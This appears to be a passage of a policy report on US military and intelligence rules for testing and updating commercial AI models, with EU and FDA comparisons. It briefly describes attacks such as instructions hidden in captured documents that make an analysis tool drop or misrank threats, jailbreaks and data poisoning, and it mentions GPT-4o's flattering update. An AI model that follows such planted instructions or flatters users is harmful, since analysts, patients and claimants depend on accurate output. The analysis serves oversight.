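The main testing duty is in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a team from across the department, headed by the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, by 1 June 2026. The team must complete a standard framework for assessing AI models by 1 June 2027, with performance standards, testing procedures and requirements for security and documentation. The Secretary must use the framework to assess every major AI system by 1 January 2028.

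The duty falls on the department, so Alder's developer would have to supply documents or access only if a contract required it. The department may use a system for two years before assessing it, and section 1533 does not require it to stop using a system that does badly. The team must also write guidelines for evaluating models that the department is considering. These could lead to assessing models during procurement, but the guidelines have no deadline of their own.

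Congress left nearly all the content to the team. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis for the legal research group LawAI, accept that detailed standards in a statute would quickly become outdated. But they think the long timetable and undefined terms such as "governance structures" will make it hard for Congress to judge the team's progress. The department must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each stage but doesn't have to tell the public, so outsiders may not learn whether it met the first deadline.

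One sensible provision requires the framework to include a way to use other agencies' assessments. The department could then rely on CAISI's tests of a model's hacking ability and focus its own testing on military uses.

### Which systems count as major

A system is major only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It is integrated with, or materially affects, an information system that is in the government's "high-impact" security category or whose compromise would seriously harm operations, assets or people.
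- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or other work of the department such as human resources.

The definition leaves out systems that the department uses solely for research, development or testing.

The "high-impact" category in section 1533 comes from information security law and reflects the damage that would follow if an intruder read, altered or disabled the system. OMB's memorandum on civilian AI uses the term differently, for AI whose output is a principal basis for an important decision. The section 1533 category does not account for the damage a model can do by giving wrong answers without any intruder, which can be just as great.

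The third condition excludes very little, so the number of users will often determine whether a system counts as major. An assistant that helps 40,000 staff draft memos could be a major system if it is connected to sensitive records, while a tool that 60 analysts use to rank reported enemy positions is not. Basumallik and colleagues make this criticism more generally, arguing that some of the most powerful systems, in the most consequential uses, may have few users.

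Counting users has some merit, because the number is easy to check and a fault in a popular tool affects more people. The department could choose to treat the analysts' tool as part of a larger targeting platform with thousands of users, and assess the whole platform. But if it treats the tool as a separate system, section 1533 does not require anyone to assess it.

### Commercial models on intelligence networks

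A separate provision of the same act, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, requires the Director of National Intelligence to ensure that the intelligence agencies' AI policies apply "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models hosted in classified environments. An agency that installed a copy of Alder therefore couldn't easily treat it as ordinary office software.

The section also requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer, or another official the director chooses, to set testing standards that are proportionate to risk and cover safety, fairness and lawfulness as well as performance. Congress listed machine translation, object detection and object recognition as use cases, all tasks for which agencies have long used specialised AI. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't include summarising and ranking reports, tasks for which an agency would be more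 likely to want Alder.

The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before acquiring them. An agency can't paste real intelligence reports into a developer's public website, so without a secure copy of the model it would have to test on invented reports, which may be easier to read than real ones. However, section 6603 has no deadline for the standards and does not expressly require an agency to test a model before buying it.

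Some organisations, such as the Defense Intelligence Agency, fall under both provisions because they are part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. If logistics planners at a military command used the same Alder-based tool, only section 1533 could apply, and only if the tool counted as a major system.

### Thirty days from release to deployment

Three weeks after the act became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memorandum with a much shorter timetable. It directs the Chief Digital and AI Officer to arrange with vendors for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and makes the ability to do this a primary criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026).

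The officer must make it possible to deploy new models within 30 days, but does not have to deploy every one. However, the strategy also requires monthly reports on how quickly its priority projects deploy AI, so there will be pressure to make full use of that ability. The same officer leads the team writing the assessment framework, and would have to explain any delay the framework's tests caused.

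Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers that the department must remove. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not in a statute, so it can't waive section 1533. But the tests in the framework will be the department's own rules, so the board could arguably waive them for a system too small to count as major.

The only model benchmarks the strategy requires are for "objectivity", by which Hegseth means freedom from ideological tuning. They were due within 90 days, by 9 April 2026, almost 14 months before the department's general framework for testing models was due.

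Suppose Alder's developer releases a new version on 1 January 2027 and another every three months. Under the strategy, the armed force could be using the first version by 31 January, four months before the framework is due and eleven months before the assessment is due. It could adopt three more versions by the end of the year. If the department assessed the analysts' tool just before the deadline, it would test the October version, and nobody would have had to assess the three versions analysts relied on earlier.

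In this example, an official could comply fully with both the act and the strategy, because Congress set only a deadline for assessment. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's paper for the Naval Postgraduate School, presents the act and the strategy as demands that programme managers now face together.

### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, covers the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that use national security systems. They must make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay".

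The memorandum does not specify a number of days for deployment. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, describe it as mandating deployment within a month, but the 30-day figure comes from Hegseth's strategy. The difference matters because the strategy does not bind agencies outside the Defense Department, such as the CIA.

Under the heading of assurance, NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. Controllability means that people can monitor and correct a system. These are reasonable aims for a safety evaluation. To check the analysts' tool for robustness, a tester could plant false reports among real ones and see whether the tool still ranked the real threats first.

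The memorandum requires "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification" but does not assign it to anyone. The buying office, the contractor, the unit that will use the tool and the Chief Digital and AI Officer could each assume that another had done it. Kane and Chaudhry make the same criticism and add that the memorandum directs no funding to the work.

Under NSPM-11, the Secretary, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days to write standard test methods and submit them to two White House officials. Those officials review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may stay secret.

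The memorandum also rescinded its Biden-era predecessor and the accompanying guidance. Any testing rules in that guidance lapsed in June, but a replacement policy on the use of AI in national security systems was not due until September. That policy should be consistent with M-25-21 where appropriate. If it included the civilian rule on testing before first use, it would fill much of the gap that section 1533 leaves.

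The dates below combine the three sets of orders.

| Deadline | What is due | Under |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Team to oversee the assessment of AI models | Section 1533 |
| 3 September 2026 | Policy on AI in national security systems; update of the autonomous weapons directive | NSPM-11 |
| 3 October 2026 | Standard test methods; faster procedures for adopting new models | NSPM-11 |
| 1 June 2027 | Framework for assessing models | Section 1533 |
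| 1 January 2028 | Assessment of all major systems | Section 1533 |
| Within 30 days of each public release | Ability to deploy the new model | January 2026 strategy |

Public sources do not show whether the agencies submitted the test methods in October. The NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on AI security that month, but it is about preparing for and managing incidents.

### When a model becomes part of an autonomous weapon

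The department has stricter rules for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023, governs how it tests and deploys them, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Basumallik and colleagues explain that if a contractor built Alder into a drone that chose its own targets, senior officials would normally have to approve the project twice. The under secretaries for policy and for research, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would have to approve it before formal development. For the second approval, before anyone used the drone in operations, the under secretary for acquisition would replace the one for research. The deputy secretary can waive this process for an urgent military need. Congress now requires the department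 to report any waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration.

The directive requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to control each shot. A commander could study the area, decide to launch a drone and then let it operate alone.

A tool that only suggests targets to an officer probably falls outside these approvals because it is not itself a weapon. The practical difference may be small if the officer accepts nearly every suggestion. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions because people can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

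NSPM-11 ordered the department to update the directive by 3 September 2026. There has been no public report since then that it has done so. An earlier defence act requires the department to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but the briefing need not be public either.

Congress may set some of the rules itself in the defence act for fiscal year 2027. The House draft that Basumallik and colleagues describe would give the department a year to update its policy and require procedures to identify the commander responsible for each use of force. The Senate draft is more detailed and would put minimum standards into law, but does not address the directive's waiver process. The drafts also include provisions on using AI agents "at scale and speed", reporting AI incidents within the department and competition among AI suppliers. Congress had still not finished the bill in October,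 when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to both armed services committees.

### What a security authorisation covers

GenAI.mil, the department's portal for commercial chatbots, opened in December 2025 to more than three million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the first model available. Officials said others, including ChatGPT, would follow soon, but ChatGPT and xAI's Grok did not arrive until 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

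*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the military received ChatGPT after months of security testing. The process took nearly nine months from the December announcement, although commercial negotiations may account for some of that time. Later versions could be faster because the department has now approved the service that hosts them. Even so, the department fell far short of its 30-day target with one of the best-known products on the market.

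All three chatbots are cleared at Impact Level 5, the highest level for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Assessors at this level examine how well the system protects that data, including who can access it, where the supplier stores it and how the supplier would keep intruders out.

Suppose Alder has this clearance and a maintenance officer asks it to summarise a long repair manual. The summary leaves out the warning to release hydraulic pressure first, and a mechanic is injured. No data leaked and no intruder got in, so the accident gives no reason to doubt the security clearance. A safety evaluation might have caught the problem by comparing several hundred summaries with their manuals and counting the missing warnings. The department may have run such tests on the chatbots, but the Impact Level 5 clearance is not evidence that it did.

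The two kinds of testing overlap. An enemy who hides instructions in a captured document might cause the analysts' tool to rank a real threat last, which is both a security failure and a safety failure. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a new requirement that the department have a security policy for all its AI. The policy must address data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Testers who look for these weaknesses have to examine the model's behaviour as well as the network around it. But they are looking for what an attacker could make the model do, so they may miss failures that happen without one, such as the missing warning in the repair manual.

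The same act sets mandatory timelines for officials who decide whether cloud services are secure enough to use, which should shorten the wait for products like ChatGPT. Congress set no comparable timeline for determining whether those products' answers are safe to rely on.

### The use of Claude in Iran

GenAI.mil is mainly for office work, but the military has also used a commercial model in targeting. According to Kane and Chaudhry, who cite press reports, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System, a military data platform, during the 2026 campaign against Iran. The system generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

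A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams of officers had reviewed them around the clock, each team would have had about 14 minutes per target. That might be enough to confirm a radar site that analysts had watched for months, but not to establish who was inside a house. The number of reviewers is not public, and some targets may have come from lists that officers had checked before the war. Testing whether the process was safe would have required giving officers a mix of good and bad suggestions at wartime speed and counting how many bad ones they approved.

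Maven almost certainly has more than 500 users, so it is probably a major system under section 1533. The department did not have to assess it under that section before the campaign and has until January 2028 to do so.

Claude was then the only frontier model approved for the department's most highly classified networks. On 1 May 2026 the department increased the number of approved vendors from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry object that the department did not add testing facilities, staff or lawyers to match.

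### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The department added vendors while it was trying to stop using Anthropic's models. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. It wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department insisted on access for all lawful purposes. When talks failed early in 2026, it designated the company a supply chain risk. In his January strategy, Hegseth had already ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

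Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The vote was 2–1, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). CCIA, a technology industry association, objects that the ruling widens the range of conduct that can make a company a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

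Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that by 10 September the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models and expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). All the work on Maven had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than both. But users can prefer a model that makes more mistakes, particularly if it answers quickly and confidently.

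The reported arguments in the dispute were about who controls the model's use, not how it performed in tests. The department has a fair point that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide what an army may lawfully do. But a model can be unreliable for a lawful use. A developer that forbids a use may be keeping its model out of a setting where nobody has tested it. That is a crude safeguard, and the developer can get it wrong. If the department removes these restrictions from every contract, its own evaluators have to find out whether the model is fit for the use, and neither the strategy nor NSPM-11 names those evaluators.

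NSPM-11 hardened the department's position. It requires agencies to prevent suppliers from disabling or changing a model without the government's approval, and directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing, so an agency could keep evaluating an excluded company's model for comparison.

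### The case for speed and the limits of testing capacity

Hegseth argues that delay is dangerous too. The strategy describes military AI as a race and says the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't always behave as intended. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the department now treats obstacles in testing, contracting and security approval as "operational risks". Michael similarly said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

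Part of this argument is persuasive. New models are often more accurate than the ones they replace, so a year of testing can mean a year of avoidable mistakes with the old model. Slow approval also leaves staff with poor tools. One official told Vincent of getting as much done in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. Michael's case for using several suppliers is stronger, because a department that depends on one model has no alternative if that model falls behind or its developer withdraws it.

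The strategy would replace much of the testing before use with field experiments, in which operators try a tool and report back within days. This works well for faults that operators can see, such as a slow search or a confusing screen, but badly for false summaries that seem plausible. An analyst who trusts such a summary has no reason to report it, and in combat the mistake may go unnoticed until forces attack the wrong building.

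Civil liberties groups object to the pace, and EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) also argues that NSPM-11 affirms constitutional rights and privacy without meaningfully protecting them.

Kane and Chaudhry think the department was right to clear away old barriers but has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. They point to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, which is likely to be stronger when a model presents precise coordinates in fluent prose. They also argue that rushed testing can defeat its own purpose, because operators stop trusting and work around a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified. Hegseth's priority projects were due to hold their first demonstrations in July 2026. The department missed that deadline and by mid-August had said nothing about the projects' status.

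Their error figures are less useful because the benchmark they cite dates from April 2025 and covers models that are now well out of date. The leading models it tested gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. This wide range supports their more lasting point that reliability varies greatly with the task.

Thirty days can be enough for a decent test of a new version, at least for some tasks. Suppose the force has prepared 2,000 old intelligence reports with agreed summaries. Alder can process them overnight. If an analyst needs five minutes to mark each result, the marking takes about 167 hours, or roughly a week for four analysts.

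The difficulty comes from the number of models and tasks. If eight vendors each release four versions a year, the same test takes about 5,300 hours a year, or full-time work for three analysts. Testing 50 different tasks would take about 150 analysts. These numbers are assumed, and software could do some of the marking, but the department seems to need prepared tests and people to mark them more than it needs extra months. The framework could supply the tests if the team finished it before June 2027.

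The 2026 act bars the Secretary from eliminating certain red teams, which play the part of attackers, and other cyber assessment units that support operational tests, unless the Secretary first gives Congress a certification. These units are experts in security, so they could help test whether a planted document misleads the analysts' tool. They would be less help in judging whether the tool ranks genuine reports correctly, because that takes intelligence analysts. NSPM-11 calls for a plan that includes an AI test range for national security uses, but building it depends on money from Congress.

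## Model updates, monitoring and repeat testing after deployment

A safety test covers only the version tested, and a commercial model rarely stays the same for long. Most retesting rules assume that a manufacturer changes its own product and knows when it does. They work less well when a developer changes a model inside another company's product, because the company that must retest may not know the model has changed.

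### Why a commercial model keeps changing

Alder's developer improves the model for all its customers at once. It may train a new version, or give the existing one more safety training so that the model refuses different requests. It can also change the standing instructions and the filters that screen questions and answers, which alters what users see without changing the model's weights. Eventually it retires old versions, because running them ties up expensive hardware.

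A company that uses a model through an API can often choose between a name that always points to the newest version and a dated version that stays fixed. Choosing the fixed version gives the company time to test the next one, but only until the developer retires the fixed version. People who use a chat assistant usually have less control over which version they get.

Even the developer can misjudge an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the change made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The model had scored well in tests before release, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. A doctor who used the assistant that week to check a doubtful diagnosis might have found it too ready to agree.

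A version with a better average score can still be worse for a particular buyer. Suppose the integrator runs 1,000 old benefit claims through two versions of Alder. Version 1 gets 30 wrong and version 2 gets 25 wrong. But version 2 repeats 10 of the old errors and makes 15 new ones, nine of them on claims with part-time earnings. Officers who had learned where version 1 went wrong would then double-check the wrong claims.

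### When a change is substantial under EU law

Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a high-risk system is substantially modified, even if only its current user will keep using it. A change is substantial only if it is unplanned and either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, so a new menu wouldn't count. A version of Alder that applies the benefit rules differently probably would, unless the integrator had planned for it, because it could affect accuracy, which is one of the Act's requirements.

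It is unclear how much planning is enough to exempt a change. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act expressly exempts changes that the provider has predetermined and documented. Alder doesn't learn from the claims it handles and changes only when someone replaces it. But the general definition also excludes planned changes, so the integrator might write in its first assessment that it will adopt any new version that passes its test on 1,000 claims. A regulator could reasonably accept this plan if the test covers everything the original assessment did. Accepting a promise to "update the model as needed" would defeat the purpose of the rule.

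The provider normally has to repeat the assessment, but Article 25 makes any third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider. Read literally, the article could make Alder's developer the provider of the claims software as soon as it replaced the underlying model. Legislators are unlikely to have intended that, since the developer changed its own model and may never have heard of the software. The more natural reading leaves the duty to repeat the assessment with the integrator, which chose to build on a model that someone else can change.

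An update can also end the exemption for products that went on sale before the high-risk rules apply, because Recital 177 treats a significant change in design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older product has no original conformity assessment in which its provider could have planned for the update. If the integrator sells its claims software in November 2027 and the developer retires version 1 the following spring, moving to version 2 could bring the software under the Act on a date that depends on the developer's schedule, more than two years before the August 2030 deadline for public authorities' systems.

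The Code of Practice expects a developer to update its model report before releasing a deliberate change that would undermine the report's conclusions. However, the report covers systemic risks and does not address benefit rules.

### Monitoring and incident reports in the EU

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its life, and to check that it still complies. Deployers can supply the data. The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, so the integrator must write it before the first sale.

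Monitoring can catch a bad update after the switch. Suppose version 2 raises the claims software's error rate from 3% to 6%. Each week, experienced officers decide 200 random claims again without seeing the software's recommendations, and the integrator investigates if it finds 11 or more errors. With version 1, this would produce a false alarm about one week in 25. With version 2, the chance of an alarm is about two in three in the first week and 88% within two weeks. If the agency handles 5,000 claims a week, version 2 will make about 300 more wrong recommendations in those two weeks than version 1 would have. Comparing the versions on old claims before the switch would have put no claimant at risk.

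Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. These include:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious harm to property or the environment
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights

The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. If version 2 refused disabled people more often than others with equally good claims, the integrator might have to report it as discrimination. A misread earnings rule that affected everyone equally might not qualify, even if it cost people a lot of money.

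The provider must also investigate. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. The integrator can't guarantee this for a model it doesn't control, because the developer could replace or retire the faulty version before anyone reproduces the error. A careful integrator would record which model version produced each answer and negotiate access to old versions for investigations.

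Under Article 26, the agency itself must monitor the software according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the software as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authority and suspend use. It then needs staff who can decide claims without the software, and an agency that bought the software to save on staff may no longer have enough of them. The agency must also update its fundamental rights impact assessment if the facts in it change.

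These duties will have little effect on the claims software until December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to it. Under the amended EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the Commission's power to relax requirements for medical devices covers only Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission can't use it to remove a hospital's duty to monitor a device and suspend its use.

### Change control plans for medical devices

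In the United States, the maker of a cleared medical device normally needs a new 510(k) clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which makes an exception for changes that the maker sets out in a predetermined change control plan and the FDA approves in advance. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

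The process works like this:

1. The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make. A company whose software finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from two more brands of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol for making them. The protocol covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how the company will release the update and inform users. Here the company might require the software to find at least 92% of the fractures in 2,000 images it has never seen.
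3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device.
5. The maker later carries out a listed change and follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another application. If it fails, the maker can't release it under the plan.

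The planned changes must keep the device within its intended use. A company couldn't use a plan to turn its fracture software into a cancer detector.

This suits the fracture company because it owns the model and decides what to change. Suppose an integrator builds a drug interaction checker on Alder and sells it to American patients. The checker would probably be a medical device. The integrator doesn't know what Alder's developer will change next or when, and it can't describe training methods it has never seen. It could ask the FDA to approve in advance any later version that passes a test of 3,000 questions. But the FDA expects applicants to specify changes whose risks it can judge beforehand, and a new version may fail in ways that the old questions weren't designed to reveal.

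The integrator can include changes to its own instructions and medicines database in the plan, and keep Alder at a fixed version until the developer retires that version. If the developer gives 60 days' notice and the FDA takes its usual target of 90 days to review a new application, the integrator would have no authorised product for at least a month. It could avoid the gap by licensing a copy of the weights, if the developer agreed. The confidential master files that the FDA has proposed would also help if developers used them to describe updates well before release.

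### Vendor changes in national security systems

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that missions depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The rule concerns what a company can do, even if it never does it. A contract can penalise an unapproved update, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still make one. A copy on a government network, like the one Alder's analysts use, comes much closer to meeting the rule.

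The memorandum binds agencies, so a company has to comply only once the rule is in its contract. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that contracts will include it. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including contracts under which those companies are only subcontractors. Alder's developer could therefore lose military business over unapproved updates even though only the defence contractor had signed with the government.

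There is a good case for requiring approval, because analysts learn how a tool behaves, and an update in the middle of an operation could change how it ranks reports without their knowing. But the same rule can delay a safety fix. Suppose the developer discovers that a sentence hidden in a captured document can make Alder leave a threat out of its summary, and fixes the fault for commercial customers. If military approval takes three weeks, analysts will keep using the vulnerable version during that time. The developer can't switch that version off, and an enemy who studies the commercial fix may work out how to exploit the fault.

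NSPM-11 does not define a material modification, name the official who approves one or provide a faster route for urgent fixes. It defines "AI incident response", which includes responding to unintentional loss of performance, but none of its published provisions uses the term. The standard test methods it ordered must cover the "sustainment" of high-security AI systems, so they may address updates.

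Agencies could reduce the delay by agreeing on types of change in advance, much as the FDA does. They could deploy a new filter against a known attack after a few hours of testing, keeping the old version ready to restore, but run the full set of tests before deploying a change to the weights. Without such an arrangement, urgent fixes could wait too long for approval. New models could also be approved too hastily, because the Defense Department wants to be able to deploy each one within 30 days of its release.

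### The House proposal on military AI incidents

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's draft *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a system for reporting AI failures across the Defense Department. It covers AI that causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or materially degrades a mission, and it also covers near misses. For example, if an updated model left a warning out of a summary and an analyst caught the omission, the department should still receive a report.

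A designated official would sort the reports by whether they need a response locally, from one programme or across the department. In the two wider categories, the official would coordinate whatever response the Secretary considers appropriate, which may include retesting. Only department-wide cases would require the department to write a corrective plan and, before it continues to use the system, confirm that any fixes in the plan are in place. The draft does not expressly require a test of whether the fixes work.

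Contractors and subcontractors at any level could report problems in good faith without losing a contract for that reason alone, which might encourage Alder's developer to disclose a weakness early. But the draft calls for "prompt" reporting without setting a number of days, and it doesn't specify who must report. The law firm Wiley's alert *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes the programme as the first of its kind and some of its details as vague.

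Two other sections of the House Armed Services Committee draft directly address updates. Section 1512 would write the 30-day deployment goal into law for the department's shared AI platforms and require a registry of each system's version history and performance. An investigator could then find out which version produced a faulty summary. Section 1513 would require procedures for "rapidly fielding" systems after material changes to their software, models, data or setting. This section would cover tools that recommend targets as well as autonomous weapons.

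None of this is law yet. The incident programme was still in the bill when the committee approved it on 4 June, according to MeriTalk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a Senate motion to take up the Senate's own version failed on 14 July, and the House passed its bill, based on the committee's text, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. By mid-October the Senate's version had still passed only in committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). On 12 November Democrats were still trying to remove an unrelated measure on cooperation with Israel, according to Ioanes's *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (2026). If Congress doesn't finish the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the next Congress will have to start again.

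### One update at three public bodies

Suppose that in March 2028 Alder's developer replaces version 1 with version 2 behind the same online connection. An EU hospital uses the chat assistant, and an EU benefits agency uses claims software that the integrator has put through a conformity assessment. An American military command this time also uses the connection instead of running its own copy of Alder. Version 2 has better general scores and stricter safety training.

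| Public body | Who must notice the change | Who must retest |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Nobody | Nobody, apart from the developer's tests for systemic risk |
| Benefits agency | The integrator, and the agency through its own monitoring | The integrator, if the change is substantial |
| Military command | The government, which must approve a material change first | NSPM-11 names nobody |

At the hospital, version 2 gives firmer answers about drug interactions, with fewer caveats. Doctors may take this for an improvement. The assistant is still an office product, so neither device law nor the AI Act's high-risk rules require anyone to check those answers. An English hospital would be better protected, because DCB0160 requires it to repeat its risk assessment when it updates health software. But its safety officer would first have to learn of the update, and the developer might announce it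 only in a general product notice.

At the benefits agency, version 2 makes the new errors on part-time earnings. The integrator should have required advance notice in its written agreement with the developer, and should run its old claims through version 2 before the switch. If it learns of the change only after the switch, it has to decide whether its software has undergone a substantial modification when officers are already using it. The agency can't easily repeat the conformity assessment, but it can run its own sample of claims and suspend use if the results are bad. M-25-21 would require an American agency to monitor its software for such changes, but lets the agency decide when to repeat the full test. The agency might also get notice from the seller under GSA's contract clause.

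At the military command, the stricter safety training causes the problem. Version 2 refuses to discuss how people make bombs, which is sensible for the public, but it therefore leaves technical details out of its summaries of reports on roadside bombs. Under NSPM-11, the command should keep using version 1 until the government approves the change, and the developer may have to keep running that version for one customer. The official who approves version 2 could find the fault by giving both versions the same hundred reports on roadside bombs. The developer's published scores would not reveal it, because a test of dangerous requests counts those refusals as correct answers.

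## Whether a test made at one stage can serve another

Dividing the testing between developers and public buyers makes sense only if each can use the other's work. The buyer should be able to learn from the developer's results what the model is like in general, and the buyer's own test should cover uses the developer couldn't foresee. Recent studies suggest that relying on developers' results works poorly, because little of what suppliers tell buyers is detailed enough to use. Buyers' own tests work better, at least for tasks where someone can say what the right answer is.

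### What suppliers tell public buyers

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies led by American state and local governments, asks suppliers to fill in an AI FactSheet. Its 23 open-ended questions include what the product is for, how the supplier trained it and how well it performs. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines 39 FactSheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025. Two researchers graded the answers on a three-point scale, and the team also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

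The officials mostly wanted to decide for themselves whether a product was good enough for their purpose. Some asked where the training data came from, whether the product would keep learning from the city's data, and how it might change. The FactSheets were most informative about what a product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top mark. But 22 got the lowest mark on training data, and 21 gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a number.

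The numbers that suppliers did give were often hard to use. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test. Another, asked about performance, said its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90%. Officials might well find that figure useful, but it doesn't measure how many of the reports were wrong.

Suppliers said so little because they assumed that competitors could get hold of anything they wrote to a public body. Many also lacked the information, because they had built their products on another company's model and had never seen its training data. The integrator that sells claims software built on Alder could leave the question about training data blank in good faith. Several people suggested adding standard answers for the most common models, since "everyone is using GPT". That seems sensible, provided the models' developers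 write those answers.

A confidential answer required by contract might be fuller than a voluntary, mostly public one. In the EU, integrators can get documentation under Article 53, but it doesn't reach the agency. Kuehnert and colleagues still consider FactSheets useful, because a vague answer can prompt a good question. They advise agencies not to treat the documents as evaluations and to combine them with independent audits, pilots and system tests.

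### Six models and 150 Nigerian messages

A buyer's own test can reveal what no supplier's document would. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026), in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, tested whether six commercial models could tell genuine Nigerian bank messages from scams. They had financial technology companies in mind as the buyers, but a government agency faces the same problem when it uses a foreign model on local material.

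The researchers wrote 150 messages, of which 66 were genuine alerts in the style of Nigerian banks and payment companies, 58 were scams and 26 were merely suspicious. They asked each model to label every message. They also gave each model 160 prompts meant to get it to write fraud material, such as a text message asking for someone's password. Each model did both tasks three times: with no standing instructions, with a general instruction to behave safely, and with instructions that named Nigerian institutions and explained how to judge their messages.

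With no instructions, GPT-4o mini flagged 54 of the 66 genuine messages as suspicious or fraudulent, and Mistral Small flagged 56. The general safety instruction helped, but it helped much more with one task than the other. These are the results for four of the models under that instruction:

| Model | Prompts that produced fraud material | Genuine messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 3.1% | 45.5% |
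| GPT-4o mini | 4.4% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | 4.4% | 13.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.3% | 4.5% |

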